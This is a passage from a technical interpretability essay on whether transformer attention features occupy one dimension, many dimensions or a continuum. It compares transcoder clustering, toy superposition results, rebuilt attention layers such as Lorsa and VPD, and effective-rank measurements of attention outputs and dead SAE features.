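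Researchers could measure the dimension more directly from the decoder vectors of the features in a cluster. If a cluster's three features write in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7), their decoder vectors have rank 2. In a real cluster, small differences between nearly identical vectors would inflate the rank, so effective rank would be a better measure. The directions that the features read matter too, because content read from only two independent directions can have at most two dimensions, even if the decoder vectors span more.

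Neither measure works if a cluster mixes unrelated attention features. If one head alone implements ten skip-trigrams, all ten have the same head-loading vector, so k-means puts them in one cluster. The rank of the decoder vectors cannot distinguish ten small features from one large one, and neither can the rank of the head's weights. Real heads do combine unrelated behaviours; the early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku has three.

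One way to detect such mixtures is to compare the present tokens that receive each feature's content. The features in an induction cluster should all send content to similar kinds of tokens, while those in a mixture of skip-trigrams should send it to different kinds.

Some clusters may not involve moving information between tokens. Jermyn and colleagues saw many features that attend only to the present token when they trained MTCs to predict the whole residual stream, and fewer when they trained them to predict only the attention output. These features have nearly the same loadings, so they could form a very large cluster.

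### How two classes can look like a continuum

Behaviours may also get more features because they are common. A sparse dictionary reduces its average error most by representing common content in detail, so it may split a common one-dimensional behaviour into several specialised features but represent a rare one with a single feature.

Bushnaq and colleagues provide some evidence that splitting is common and uneven. They compared MLP transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features, trained on the same small model. Of the features in the smaller dictionary, 57% had more than one close match in the larger one, where a close match is an output direction with a cosine similarity above 0.5. With their own method of decomposing weights, an equally large increase in size produced multiple matches for only 2.7% of the parts. These figures are for MLPs, but an MTC is also a sparse dictionary and could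 split features for the same reason.

An invented example shows how this could hide two classes. Suppose a layer has 5,460 skip-trigrams with an OV dimension of 1 and 85 copying features with an OV dimension of 16, and nothing in between. Clustering works perfectly, so every attention feature gets its own cluster. The rarest behaviours get one MTC feature per dimension, and more common ones get 4, 16, 64 or more. In both classes, each time the number of MTC features per dimension goes up fourfold, the number of attention features falls to a quarter.

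| MTC features in cluster | Skip-trigrams | Copying features | All clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 0 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 0 | 1,024 |
| 16 | 256 | 64 | 320 |
| 64 | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| 256 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The number of clusters falls by a factor of 4 at every step except one, where it falls by 3.2. On logarithmic axes the counts lie close to a straight line, and the kink would be easy to miss in noisy data. An analyst would see a power law across three orders of magnitude and might conclude that OV dimension varies continuously. The large clusters would also be misleading, because 340 of the 425 clusters with at least 16 features are skip-trigrams.

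Measuring the decoder vectors would reveal the two classes, since their effective rank would be about 1 in every skip-trigram cluster and about 16 in every copying cluster. The assumption that an MTC would split one skip-trigram into 1,024 features is extreme. But a cluster of that size could also consist of many different skip-trigrams that use the same head. Its effective rank would be high too, so the analyst would need to compare the tokens that the content reaches as well.

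The example works because the number of features per dimension varies much more than the dimension does. If every behaviour had one feature per dimension, there would be 5,460 clusters of one feature and 85 clusters of 16, and the two classes would be obvious. Wide variation is plausible because word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow a power law, and skip-trigram frequencies may too.

Training MTCs of several sizes would help distinguish the two explanations. In a dictionary with four times as many features, a cluster whose size comes from splitting should contain more features but have about the same effective rank.

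### Effects of the clustering method

K-means always returns k groups, whether or not the data contain any. It also tends to split large groups and merge small ones, because it minimises the total squared distance between each vector and the centre of its group.

Suppose two small groups of two features each are 0.5 apart, and a large group of 2,000 features is scattered around its centre with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each direction. Merging the small groups adds 0.25 to the total squared distance. Splitting the large group in half removes about 0.51 if the scatter follows a normal distribution. K-means therefore gets a lower total by using a centre to split the large group than by using it to keep the small groups apart. If k is large enough to separate the small groups, k-means will also split the large one.

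Both errors produce clusters of intermediate size, where a gap would otherwise appear. Varying k may not solve the problem, because there may be no value of k that keeps both the small and large groups intact.

The scale of the loading vectors can also affect the clustering. Doubling a feature's loadings and halving its decoder vector leaves its output unchanged, so loadings of (0.6, 0.4) and (1.2, 0.8) describe the same attention pattern up to a constant. Unless researchers first scale all the vectors to the same length, k-means may put these two features in different clusters.

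Jermyn and colleagues report no comparison with data that lack the structure they were looking for. One simple comparison would be to shuffle each head's loadings among the features, which preserves how much the layer uses each head but destroys the combinations. If k-means found the same power law in the shuffled data, the original result would provide no evidence about attention features. Another check would be to train an MTC on an artificial layer that contains two classes and see whether the method finds them.

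A method in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* from May 2023 might also help choose k. It addresses the related problem of choosing a dictionary size without splitting true features into parts. The team generated sparse data with a known number of features, projected it into 32 dimensions, and trained dictionaries of many sizes. For each dictionary, they measured the error and the total information needed to describe the dictionary and its activations. A larger dictionary takes more information to describe, but its activations are sparser and take less. Dictionaries with the correct number of features had the best trade-off between error and information. The team thought a similar optimum in real data would be significant evidence of real features. The same approach could show whether some number of head-loading clusters describes an MTC especially well.

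### Why a continuum is still plausible

These problems weaken the evidence for a continuum without supporting the existence of two classes. The two-class hypothesis was an extrapolation from two behaviours, and two reasonable attempts to confirm it, using different tools, failed. If attention features formed two classes and dictionaries did not split them very unevenly, at least one of the experiments should have shown some irregularity.

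Intermediate dimensions also seem natural for some kinds of content. Copying the day of the week as a circle takes two directions, and copying the whole character-count curve would take about six. The value matrix in Christensen and Smith's small induction model had 11 pieces.

The value pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues found in their 67-million-parameter model provide further examples. For each key piece that helps to direct attention, they looked for value pieces that are often important at the same token. Attention from a verb such as "is" to an earlier "it" was associated with four value pieces, and attention to an earlier "there" was associated with the same four and a fifth. Attention to punctuation, brackets and newlines was associated with 17, and some others had weaker associations. Each piece has rank one, so these behaviours may have OV dimensions of up to about 4, 5 and 17.

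The counts are rough because they depend on how strong an association must be to be included, and later layers may not use all of the content. One value piece appears in the lists for all three behaviours, so attention features may share some of their content. If they do, no division into separate clusters would be exact.

These examples rule out the strictest form of the hypothesis, in which every attention feature either moves one direction or copies nearly everything. But they are too few to show the overall distribution. A model could have a few dozen behaviours of intermediate size and still have most of its attention features near one dimension or near the limit of its heads.

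It is also unclear how far the result applies to other models. Both experiments used 18-layer models, and the heads limit how much information an attention feature can move. A model with 512-dimensional heads, or one in which many heads share their values, might have a different distribution of feature dimensions.

### Preferred fractions in toy models

Research on superposition did find discrete values of something called dimensionality, but it is a different quantity. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues asked how much of a dimension each feature gets when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. If W_i is the vector that represents feature i, and Ŵ_i is the same vector scaled to length 1, the feature's dimensionality is

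D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)².

The numerator measures how strongly the network represents feature i. The denominator adds up the squared overlaps of all the features, including feature i itself, with feature i's direction. A feature whose direction no other feature overlaps has a dimensionality of 1. If two features of length 1 point in opposite directions, each has a dimensionality of 1 / (1 + 1) = 1/2. If five such features form a regular pentagon, the squared overlaps are 1 for the feature itself, about 0.10 for each of its two neighbours and about 0.65 for each of the other two. These add up to 2.5, so each feature has a dimensionality of 2/5.

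Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions and varied how rarely the features occurred. As the features became rarer, the number of dimensions per stored feature stayed near 1 and near 1/2 over a range of settings rather than falling smoothly. The values for individual features clustered at particular fractions, each of which corresponds to a symmetrical arrangement of features.

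| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions they share | Dimensionality of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Less regular arrangements broke up into these. For example, five features in three dimensions formed a triangle, whose features each had a dimensionality of 2/3, and a separate opposite pair, whose features each had 1/2, although all five could have had 3/5. The triangle and the pair were at right angles, so features in one did not interfere with features in the other.

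OV dimension counts how many directions an attention feature moves, so it is at least 1 for any feature that moves something. Fractional dimensionality is the share of a direction that a one-dimensional feature has to itself, so it is at most 1. If five skip-trigrams write their content along directions that form a pentagon, each has an OV dimension of 1 and a fractional dimensionality of 2/5. We therefore can't infer from preferred fractions whether there are also attention features with OV dimensions of 5, 10 or 50.

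The fractions also depend on artificial conditions. When Elhage and colleagues varied how often one of five features in a pentagon occurred, the pentagon stretched smoothly, giving that feature more space if it was more common and less if it was rarer. Once the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network stopped representing it and arranged the remaining four as two opposite pairs. Features in real networks surely differ in frequency and importance, and Elhage and colleagues expected real superposition to be uneven in this way. This mixture of smooth stretching and occasional jumps might not produce a few clean fractions.

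Anthropic added in May 2023 that the regular shapes depend on how long the network trains and on how many features compete for each dimension, which further qualified the finding. In some settings, the shapes appeared only with more competition and longer training. The team did not understand why features the network ends up not storing should affect the arrangement of the others. They suggested that these features might add noise, or that the network might store them very weakly after all.

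### Follow-up work up to late 2026

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the clustering experiments or a study of MTCs whose features can move different numbers of dimensions. Jermyn and colleagues thought that MTCs with a range of feature dimensions, much like a layer whose heads have different sizes, would probably be worth studying.

The attention units of He and colleagues cannot fill this gap. Each unit moves information along one direction, and in Pythia-160M the units share query and key weights in groups of 64. Grouping units by attention pattern would therefore mostly recover the group size the researchers chose.

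The closest existing work is on MLPs. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, replaced an MLP with a large set of linear maps, only a few of which are active at a time. For an input x, the output is

Σ_t φ(e_t · x − b_t) U_t V_t x.

The factor φ(e_t · x − b_t) determines whether and how strongly map t is active. The product U_t V_t is a matrix of limited rank, so one map can carry many dimensions, unlike a transcoder feature.

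In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the best results came from mixing maps with five different maximum ranks. For every map with a maximum rank of 512, there were two at 256, four at 128, eight at 64 and sixteen at 32. With the same total number of parameters, this mixture gave a better trade-off between error and sparsity than maps of equal rank. The higher-rank maps, such as one that responds to full stops, also tended to be active more often. If attention works similarly, large clusters of MTC features could be both active more often and higher in dimension, and it would be hard to tell which of the two explains their size.

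Lindsey and colleagues chose the ranks in advance without fully exploring the alternatives, and they set the number of maps at each rank to follow a power law. Their sparsity penalty also favours high-rank maps because it uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. With this norm, 256 equally strong directions add 16 units to the penalty if they share one map, but 256 units if each has its own. The result suggests that a range of ranks is useful for describing an MLP, but it doesn't show how the MLP's own computations are distributed across ranks.

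Researchers would learn more about attention by giving each feature a high maximum rank, penalising the dimensions it uses, and measuring the effective ranks after training. The results would still depend on the penalty, so researchers would have to check that any gap in the distribution of ranks persists at different penalty strengths.

The clustering method of Bushnaq and colleagues shows how much such a choice can matter. Each time a group of weight pieces is active, the method charges log₂ k + α · r, where k is the number of groups, r is the rank of the group, and α sets the price of rank. Two equally frequent rank-one pieces should merge if

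α < p / (1 − p) · (log₂ k) / 2,

where p is the probability that one piece is important when the other is. With 10,000 groups and p = 0.5, they merge if α is below about 6.6. With p = 0.9, they merge if α is below about 60. A lower α therefore yields fewer groups with higher ranks, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune it carefully. Their method also compares pieces only at the same token position, so it could fail to group the query and key pieces of an induction head, which may never be active at the same position.

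## Rebuilding attention layers from smaller parts

Clustering transcoder features gives only an indirect estimate of an attention feature's dimension. A more direct approach is to rebuild an attention layer out of parts that each do one thing and count the dimensions each part uses. Some researchers have trained a new layer to imitate the original, while others have split the original weights into a sum of simpler matrices.

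The constraints researchers set in advance limit what they can learn from a rebuilt layer. For example, if they allow each part only one direction of content, they cannot find a part with an OV dimension of 10.

| Method | One part | OV dimension of a part | QK dimension of a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention replacement layer | A head in a much wider layer | Discovered, under a penalty | Discovered, under the same penalty |
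| Gated attention block | A head with an added gate | Up to the head dimension, not measured | Up to the head dimension, not measured |
| Low-rank sparse attention | A unit with one direction of content | Fixed at 1 | Up to 64 or 128, set in advance |
| Adversarial parameter decomposition | A rank-one piece of a weight matrix | At most 1 per piece, discovered for groups | At most 1 per piece, discovered for groups |

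### A wide layer of penalised heads

Jermyn and colleagues began with the most ambitious version, the attention replacement layer. It has many more heads than the layer it replaces and learns to produce the same output from the same input by minimising mean squared error. Each head should end up as one attention feature, and the ranks of its QK and OV circuits would be the feature's two dimensions. The nuclear-norm penalty pushes unrelated skip-trigrams into separate heads and keeps induction in a single head. In some versions, the team also penalised heads for spreading their attention over many tokens.

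Some heads in the trained layers implemented particular skip-trigrams, and others appeared to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues mostly blame the training setup. They found it hard to run large numbers of heads efficiently, had many loss functions and settings to choose from, and lacked a clear numerical measure of which version was better. They report no ranks for the heads they recovered, so the one method that could have measured both dimensions of each feature has not yet produced a distribution for either. They think the approach could probably work and may return to it.

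In a model shaped like GPT-2 small, one full-sized head has 4 × 768 × 64 = 196,608 weights. A replacement layer with 6,144 such heads would have about 1.2 billion weights, roughly ten times as many as the whole of GPT-2 small, and would have to compute 6,144 attention patterns for every text.

### Gates that keep heads apart

A smaller project tested gated attention blocks on toy data. A gated block also has more heads than the original layer and is trained to reproduce its output. Each head computes a second, shorter query and key besides the usual pair. Their dot product, limited to between 0 and 1, is a gate that multiplies the attention weight between the two tokens. A penalty favors fully opening one head's gate over partly opening several.

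The toy data contained skip-trigrams in which the same earlier token has different completions depending on the current token. In one experiment, a one-layer model with four heads learned five of these. Four of them still worked when only one particular head was left, but the fifth needed all four heads. In the gated block, which had eight heads, every skip-trigram depended on a single head.

This shows that a wider layer can do the same job without sharing skip-trigrams between heads. It doesn't tell us about dimension, because the heads keep their full size and the penalty ignores rank. It could even be misleading for features with a large OV dimension, because the penalty discourages two heads from attending between the same tokens even when they do so to carry different content. The researchers did not test the method on a real language model.

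### Thousands of units with one direction each

He and colleagues used much smaller parts. In low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, each unit reads one direction w_v at the attended tokens and writes one direction w_o at the present token. If the unit's attention weights are A_ij, its activation at position i is

z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w_v · x_j),

and it contributes z_i w_o to the output. Only the units with the largest activations at a position contribute there. The training target is again the mean squared error between the new layer's output and the original's.

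He et al. trained Lorsa on every layer of two models. In each layer of Pythia-160M, they replaced the 12 heads of 64 dimensions with about 6,000 units, 64 of them active at each token. In each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced the 32 heads of 128 dimensions with about 32,000 units, 128 of them active at each token.

Ideally, each unit would also have a one-dimensional QK circuit, but the reconstruction became much worse when the QK dimension fell below that of the original heads. So the units kept queries and keys of 64 or 128 dimensions. To limit the number of parameters, groups of 64 or 128 units share one set of query and key weights, which takes no more parameters than giving each unit its own one-dimensional QK circuit. Each group is almost an ordinary head, except that its value dimensions switch on and off separately. Some groups contain related units, while others have no obvious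 theme.

The failure of small QK circuits may mean that attention units need several query-key matches. He et al. kept the number of parameters constant in this comparison, so a smaller layer does not explain the failure. But every unit has to produce a complete set of attention weights, including low weights for all the tokens it should ignore. That could take more dimensions than the number of matches that define the unit's condition.

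Another comparison is relevant to whether features are spread over heads. When He and colleagues froze the units' query and key weights at the original heads' values, the units left 12.4% of the output variance unexplained, compared with 11.3% when those weights were trained from scratch. A unit with frozen weights can use only one original head's attention pattern. Jermyn and colleagues imposed a similar restriction on multitoken transcoders and needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. These results don't necessarily conflict, because He and colleagues instead fixed the number of active parts and measured the error.

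Lorsa recovered several known types of head in finer detail, including induction heads, heads that continue a sequence such as "one, two", and heads that attend to the first token when they have nothing to move. In an automated test of how well a language model could explain them, Lorsa's units scored higher than SAE features in six comparisons, lower in three and about the same in 15. But most of the units were never active. He and colleagues also did not find units in different layers that work together as the two heads in induction do.

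In the Lorsa arithmetic example, every unit has an OV dimension of 1. Given "36+62=", Llama-3.1-8B has to bring both numbers to the final position. Three units carry the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. Another three units identify the second number. Lorsa therefore represents "fetch the first number" as several one-dimensional units, and it cannot tell whether this is actually a single feature with an OV dimension of at least three.

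Researchers can also build small parts into a model from the start. In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin (2026) trained 125-million-parameter models in which a sigmoid function limits each entry of a value vector to between 0 and 1, so that each entry can act as a detector for one property. Across five designs, 44% to 62% of the entries became selective detectors, with little loss in model quality. These heads have the usual number of value dimensions, but each dimension is easier to interpret. The result does not show how ordinary models arrange their content.

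### Splitting the original weights

Adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, keeps the original layer and splits its weights. Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, write each weight matrix as

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ.

Each term is a rank-one piece that reads from the direction v_c and writes to the direction u_c. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the pieces can overlap as features in superposition do. A separate remainder term accounts for any difference between the sum of the pieces and the original weights, and training keeps it small.

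A second network estimates how important each piece is at each token, from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 has to stay at full strength, but one with an importance of 0 should be able to take any strength from 0 to 1 without changing the model's predictions. During training, the method sometimes sets these strengths at random and sometimes searches for the combination of strengths that damages the predictions most. Further penalties keep the number of important pieces low and discourage pieces from being important very often.

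The adversarial search can keep a decomposition from understating a mechanism's dimension. Suppose a matrix contains a mechanism that copies a point on a circle, which takes two dimensions. A decomposition could use twelve pieces, each of which reads and writes one of twelve evenly spaced directions, and mark only the piece closest to the current point as important. The mechanism would then look one-dimensional on every input. This decomposition would fail the test because the other eleven pieces have to be harmless at any strength. With all twelve at full strength, the output would be six times too long, and with only some of them on, it could also point in the wrong direction. Two perpendicular pieces that are both important whenever the mechanism is in use would pass.

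Evidence suggests that the method avoids such splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary's size. Christensen and Smith, who applied an earlier version of the method to GPT-2, warned that if a decomposition uses only a small part of a model, training can write new computations into the unused pieces.

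The main experiment used a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, d_model = 768 and six 128-dimensional attention heads per layer. About 10,000 pieces were in use across its 24 weight matrices, with 205 in use at a typical token. The numbers for the attention part of the second layer follow.

| Matrix | Pieces in use |
|---|---|
| Query | 15 |
| Key | 48 |
| Value | 226 |
| Output | 97 |

These counts suggest that the layer uses far fewer dimensions to decide where to attend than to carry content. If only 15 query pieces matter, the useful part of each head's QK circuit has rank at most 15, although the head has 128 dimensions. This may not hold for other layers, because the second layer used far fewer pieces than any other.

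The decomposition is also imperfect. The model's loss was 2.72 with all the pieces, close to the original 2.71, but 2.94 with only the important ones. The original model had already reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training. Predictions worsened only somewhat after 20 steps of adversarial search, but severely after 160. Some pieces that the method marks as unimportant can therefore still harm the predictions in combination, and piece counts are only estimates of dimension.

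### Attention to previous tokens

Many earlier methods treat each head separately, but VPD splits the query weights of all heads in a layer together. Each query piece reads one direction from the residual stream and writes into the queries of every head. Key pieces work the same way. If u_c^h is the part of piece c that belongs to head h, the score in that head is

Σ_c Σ_c′ (v_c · x_i) (v_c′ · x_j) (u_c^h · R u_c′^h),

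before the usual scaling, with c running over query pieces and c′ over key pieces. R is the rotation that rotary embeddings apply, which depends on the distance between the two tokens. The last factor gives the strength of a pair of pieces in each head at each distance.

One head in the second layer places about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and four of the other five heads seem at least weakly involved in the same behaviour. The query piece behind it is important on 96.7% of tokens and the key piece on 99.8%, and each is the largest piece in its matrix. In several heads, the two pieces together raise the attention score most when tokens are close together, and add little or even lower it when they are far apart.

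Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect. The query piece also takes part in other behaviours, so subtracting only this query-key pair's contribution to the attention scores is a more specific test. This also destroyed the attention to recent tokens on the example texts. Together, these results are strong evidence that a single query-key match controls the behaviour in several heads.

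This match has a QK dimension of 1, but it can occupy many of a head's 128 dimensions. Rotary embeddings rotate pairs of query and key entries at different speeds. A single pair produces a score that rises and falls regularly with distance, so several pairs with different speeds must be combined to produce a sharp peak only at short distances.

The evidence that these heads read different content is weaker. The directions they read overlap about as much as those of random matrices, or slightly less. Random overlap is low because a random 128-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space captures, on average, only a sixth of a vector's squared length. The directions the heads write overlap about as much as random ones, or slightly more. The layer may therefore read more from the previous token than any single head could, though Bushnaq and colleagues call the effects very weak.

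The piece counts give further reason for doubt. If only 97 pieces of the output matrix matter, the six heads together write along at most 97 directions that affect the model's predictions, while a single head can write along 128. The heads may well read different parts of the residual stream, but the information they move could still fit within the rank of one head. One could test this directly by restricting the previous-token behaviour to the 128 most useful dimensions of content and checking whether the predictions get worse.

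### Attention to syntax boundaries

The same query piece also pairs with a different key piece to help the model attend to punctuation, brackets and newlines. This key piece is important on 16% of tokens, including some common words such as "the" and "and". Because the query piece is nearly always active, the key piece determines whether the behaviour occurs.

This pair is strongest at longer distances, though heads differ in how far back they attend. In the main previous-token head, the pair seems to make boundary tokens attend to themselves. The heads again read from fairly different directions, but the directions they write to are somewhat more similar than they would be for random matrices.

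Bushnaq and colleagues did not trace how later layers use this content. They suggest that it could help the model close brackets, continue a list in the right format, or track whether a token is inside a quotation. These uses would need more than one bit of information about the boundary token, which fits the behaviour's estimated OV dimension of up to about 17. Its QK dimension appears to be only 1, so attention that depends on a simple condition can still move complex content.

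### Can rank-one pieces reveal a larger unit?

A multidimensional unit should appear in VPD as several pieces that are important at the same times. The number of pieces is a guide to the unit's dimension but does not always equal it.

The attention from verbs such as "is" to an earlier "it" or "there" is a good example. It involves one query piece, which reads a direction a, and two key pieces, which read b_1 and b_2. If their strengths in a head at a given distance are s_1 and s_2, their total contribution to the score is

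s_1 (a · x_i)(b_1 · x_j) + s_2 (a · x_i)(b_2 · x_j) = (a · x_i) ((s_1 b_1 + s_2 b_2) · x_j).

This is a single product, so the QK dimension is 1 even though the decomposition contains two query-key pairs. The QK dimension can't exceed either the number of query pieces or the number of key pieces.

A piece can also contain more than one unit. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some pieces take part in two unrelated computations, one when the input points along the piece's reading direction and another when it points the opposite way. In an online discussion of the paper, they acknowledged that the method would struggle to separate circuits that are used on every token or that are always used together. The previous-token pieces are important on almost every token, so they could combine several such circuits.

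The clustering step is meant to combine pieces into whole units. It starts with every piece in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups, usually choosing one of the merges that shorten the overall description most. The final grouping is the one reached when further merging no longer shortens the description. A group can contain pieces from several matrices, and its rank is a candidate for the unit's dimension. Clustering is therefore the only step in VPD that could find attention features with different OV dimensions and show how common each dimension is.

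Clustering is currently poorly suited to attention. It compares pieces only at the same token, so it would tend to split an occasionally active attention feature into at least two groups, one for the attended token and one for the present token. It would also tend to merge pieces that are important almost everywhere, regardless of what they do.

It is also unclear whether the groups are stable across runs. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with different random seeds and matched each piece to the most similar one in another run. The average similarity (where 1 means identical) was 0.28 for single pieces and 0.32 for groups. Low similarity between single pieces need not be a problem. For example, copying a point on a circle can be split into two perpendicular pieces in infinitely many equally good ways. But the group that contains both pieces should be nearly the same in every run. Grouping raised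 the similarity only slightly, so either the clustering is finding the wrong groups or the runs differ in more than how they divide up each unit.

Even a correct grouping could be hard to interpret. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) points out that features of varying rank may be a challenge for any unsupervised method of splitting QK circuits. Several parts might also show the same visible behaviour, such as attending to the same token, which would make it hard to tell what each contributes.

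### Rank-one pieces in larger models

The later *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) also uses rank-one pieces but has a different rule for when each piece is active. The method trains a sparse code, much like an SAE's, to reconstruct the residual stream, and each entry of the code switches one piece on or off. The active pieces must reproduce the output of their own weight matrix, so training does not depend on their effects on the model's final output.

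Cao and colleagues compared the two methods on one weight matrix from each of three models. They gave a language model four texts on which one piece was active and a fifth on which a different piece was active, and asked it to pick out the odd one. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model and matrix | New method | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, MLP input | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP output | 62% | 20% |
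| Qwen-3-8B, attention output | 57% | 22% |

VPD performed close to chance on both larger models, even when the researchers ignored texts on which a piece was only weakly important. This raises concerns about using VPD at scale, although the comparison comes from the developers of a rival method and covers only one attention matrix.

They also decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small. In a known induction head, one query piece was active on names and one key piece was active on tokens that follow names. Removing this pair suppressed the head's induction pattern. General induction may therefore consist of several narrower matches, each for a class of tokens, which would give it a QK dimension above 1.

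However, the number of such pieces is a poor measure of dimension. Cao and colleagues left out VPD's requirement that inactive pieces be harmless at any strength, because it had mixed or negative effects on their results. Without that requirement, nothing prevents the method from splitting a two-dimensional mechanism into twelve pieces. Their decomposition provides 6,144 pieces for each matrix, although no matrix has a rank above 768.

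## How many dimensions the moved information occupies

Instead of rebuilding a layer, researchers can record what its original heads write and count the directions that the recordings occupy.

### Effective rank and stable rank

The recordings form a matrix with one row per token, and researchers usually subtract the average row first. They then summarise the matrix with measures that, unlike its ordinary rank, give weak directions less weight. If the singular values are σ_1, σ_2 and so on, from largest to smallest, two such measures are

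effective rank = exp(−Σ_k p_k ln p_k), where p_k = σ_k / Σ_j σ_j

stable rank = Σ_k σ_k² / σ_1².

For a flat spectrum of 4, 4, 4 and 4, each share p_k is 1/4, the exponent is ln 4, and the effective rank is 4. The stable rank is 64/16, which is also 4. For a steeper spectrum of 8, 4, 2 and 2, the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The exponent is 1.21, so the effective rank is about 3.4, while the stable rank is 88/64, or about 1.4.

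The stable rank mainly measures how far the strongest direction exceeds the others, so it can be low even when there are many weaker directions. If a 128-dimensional head has one singular value equal to 30 and 127 equal to 1, its effective rank is about 82 but its stable rank is only about 1.1.

Two effective ranks may not be comparable either. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) applies the formula to squared singular values, computed over the token positions of a single prompt. Squaring alone would lower the effective rank of the steeper example from 3.4 to 2.3.

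### The output of a whole attention layer

The 2026 revision of *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* reports the effective rank of what attention layers add to the residual stream, based on 10 million vectors from each site studied. Attention outputs typically had an effective rank of about 60% of d_model, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where d_model is 4,096, the effective rank of the attention output averaged 2,523 across five separate samples. The standard deviation was 0.4, so sampling error is negligible.

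The paper also gives figures for the middle layers of other models. As percentages of d_model, they are:

| Model and text | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, mixed English | 67% | 92% | 85% |
| Pythia-160M, mixed English | 57% | 77% | 86% |
| Pythia-2.8B, mixed English | 65% | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed English | 44% | 58% | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 58% | 87% | 77% |
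| Qwen3-8B, code | 59% | 85% | 49% |

Attention outputs have a lower effective rank than MLP outputs in every row, but the residual stream has the lowest effective rank of the three in Qwen3-4B and in Qwen3-8B on code.

A second test measured how many directions matter for the model's predictions. The researchers set the attention output of the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B to zero, which raised the loss, and then restored its directions in order of strength. Restoring 39.1% of them, or about 1,600, removed more than 99% of the increase. The same recovery took 95.3% of directions for the MLP output and 96.9% for the residual stream. Zeroing the residual stream must raise the loss far more than zeroing one attention layer, so the 99% threshold is stricter for attention because the remaining 1% is a smaller loss.

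### Why the output matrix lowers the rank

Low rank in the attention output could come from the heads' results or from the matrix that writes them to the residual stream. Let z be the results of all heads in a layer, joined into one vector, and let W_O now stand for the full output matrix of the layer, so that the attention output is o = W_O z. For any direction e of length 1 in the residual stream,

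Var(e · o) = ‖v‖² · Var(v̂ · z), where v = W_Oᵀ e and v̂ = v / ‖v‖.

The output's variance along a direction depends on how strongly the matrix amplifies that direction and how much the heads' results vary along it. If the results vary equally along two directions but the matrix scales one by 1 and the other by 0.1, the second ends up with a hundredth of the first's variance.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest output directions mostly reflect variation in the heads' results, while the output matrix causes most of the decline among the weakest directions. The researchers explain this by heads writing to overlapping directions. The 32 heads have 128 dimensions each, and the total of 4,096 exactly matches the width of the residual stream, so the heads could fill it only if they did not overlap at all. The researchers also found that a single head's outputs occupy nearly all 128 of its dimensions,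 which counts against the alternative explanation that each head uses only a few.

The paper connects the overlap with attention superposition, but overlap can also occur without superposition if several heads write to the same direction because a later layer reads it.

Some of this overlap would occur by chance. If the heads' results varied equally in every direction and the output matrix were random, the effective rank would be about 80% of d_model. An MLP's output matrix in this model has 3.5 times as many columns as rows, and the same calculation for a random matrix of that shape gives about 96%. Part of the gap between attention and MLP outputs could therefore come from the shapes of the matrices rather than from what the model learned.

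### Dead features in sparse autoencoders

Low rank also appears to make SAEs harder to train on attention outputs. Many of their features stay dead, which in this paper means inactive on all of 10 million tokens. In an SAE trained on the attention output of layer 7, 76% of features were dead, compared with 0.06% in one trained on the residual stream after that layer. Both SAEs had 32,768 features, with 64 active at a time.

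Effective rank cannot be the only cause of dead features. The residual stream has nearly the same effective rank after layer 15 (3,611) as after layer 23 (3,634). But with 32 features active at a time, 46% of features were dead after layer 15 and 0.3% after layer 23.

A plausible explanation is that SAE features start in random directions and only a few can be active at once. If activations vary mainly within 768 of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has on average less than a fifth of its squared length within those 768, so it responds only weakly. Features that happen to be active early turn towards the directions in use and respond more strongly. The others then rarely become active, and they receive no training signal while inactive. The researchers leave the cause open.

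Their remedy, active subspace initialization, starts every feature within the 768 directions that the activations use most. It projects each random decoder vector onto the subspace spanned by these directions and copies the result to the encoder. Training can still move features out of this subspace. With 32,768 features, 50 active at a time, the average number of dead features fell from 16,144 to 4, and the normalised reconstruction error fell from 0.334 to 0.317. Starting features in a random subspace instead made the results worse, so the benefit depends on choosing the directions that the activations use.

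Standard training left 87% of about a million features dead. The new starting point alone left many dead, and the share fell below 1% only when training also used SparseAdam. This optimiser updates a feature only when the feature is active, so outdated momentum does not build up while it is inactive. Low rank therefore explains only part of the 87%.

The new method produced more live features than standard training, and its features were about as easy to interpret. In a blind rating, 31 of 50 features from the new method had a clear pattern with at most two exceptions, compared with 30 of 50 from standard training. The method also sharply reduced the number of dead units in low-rank sparse attention.

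### Why a layer's rank is not a feature's dimension

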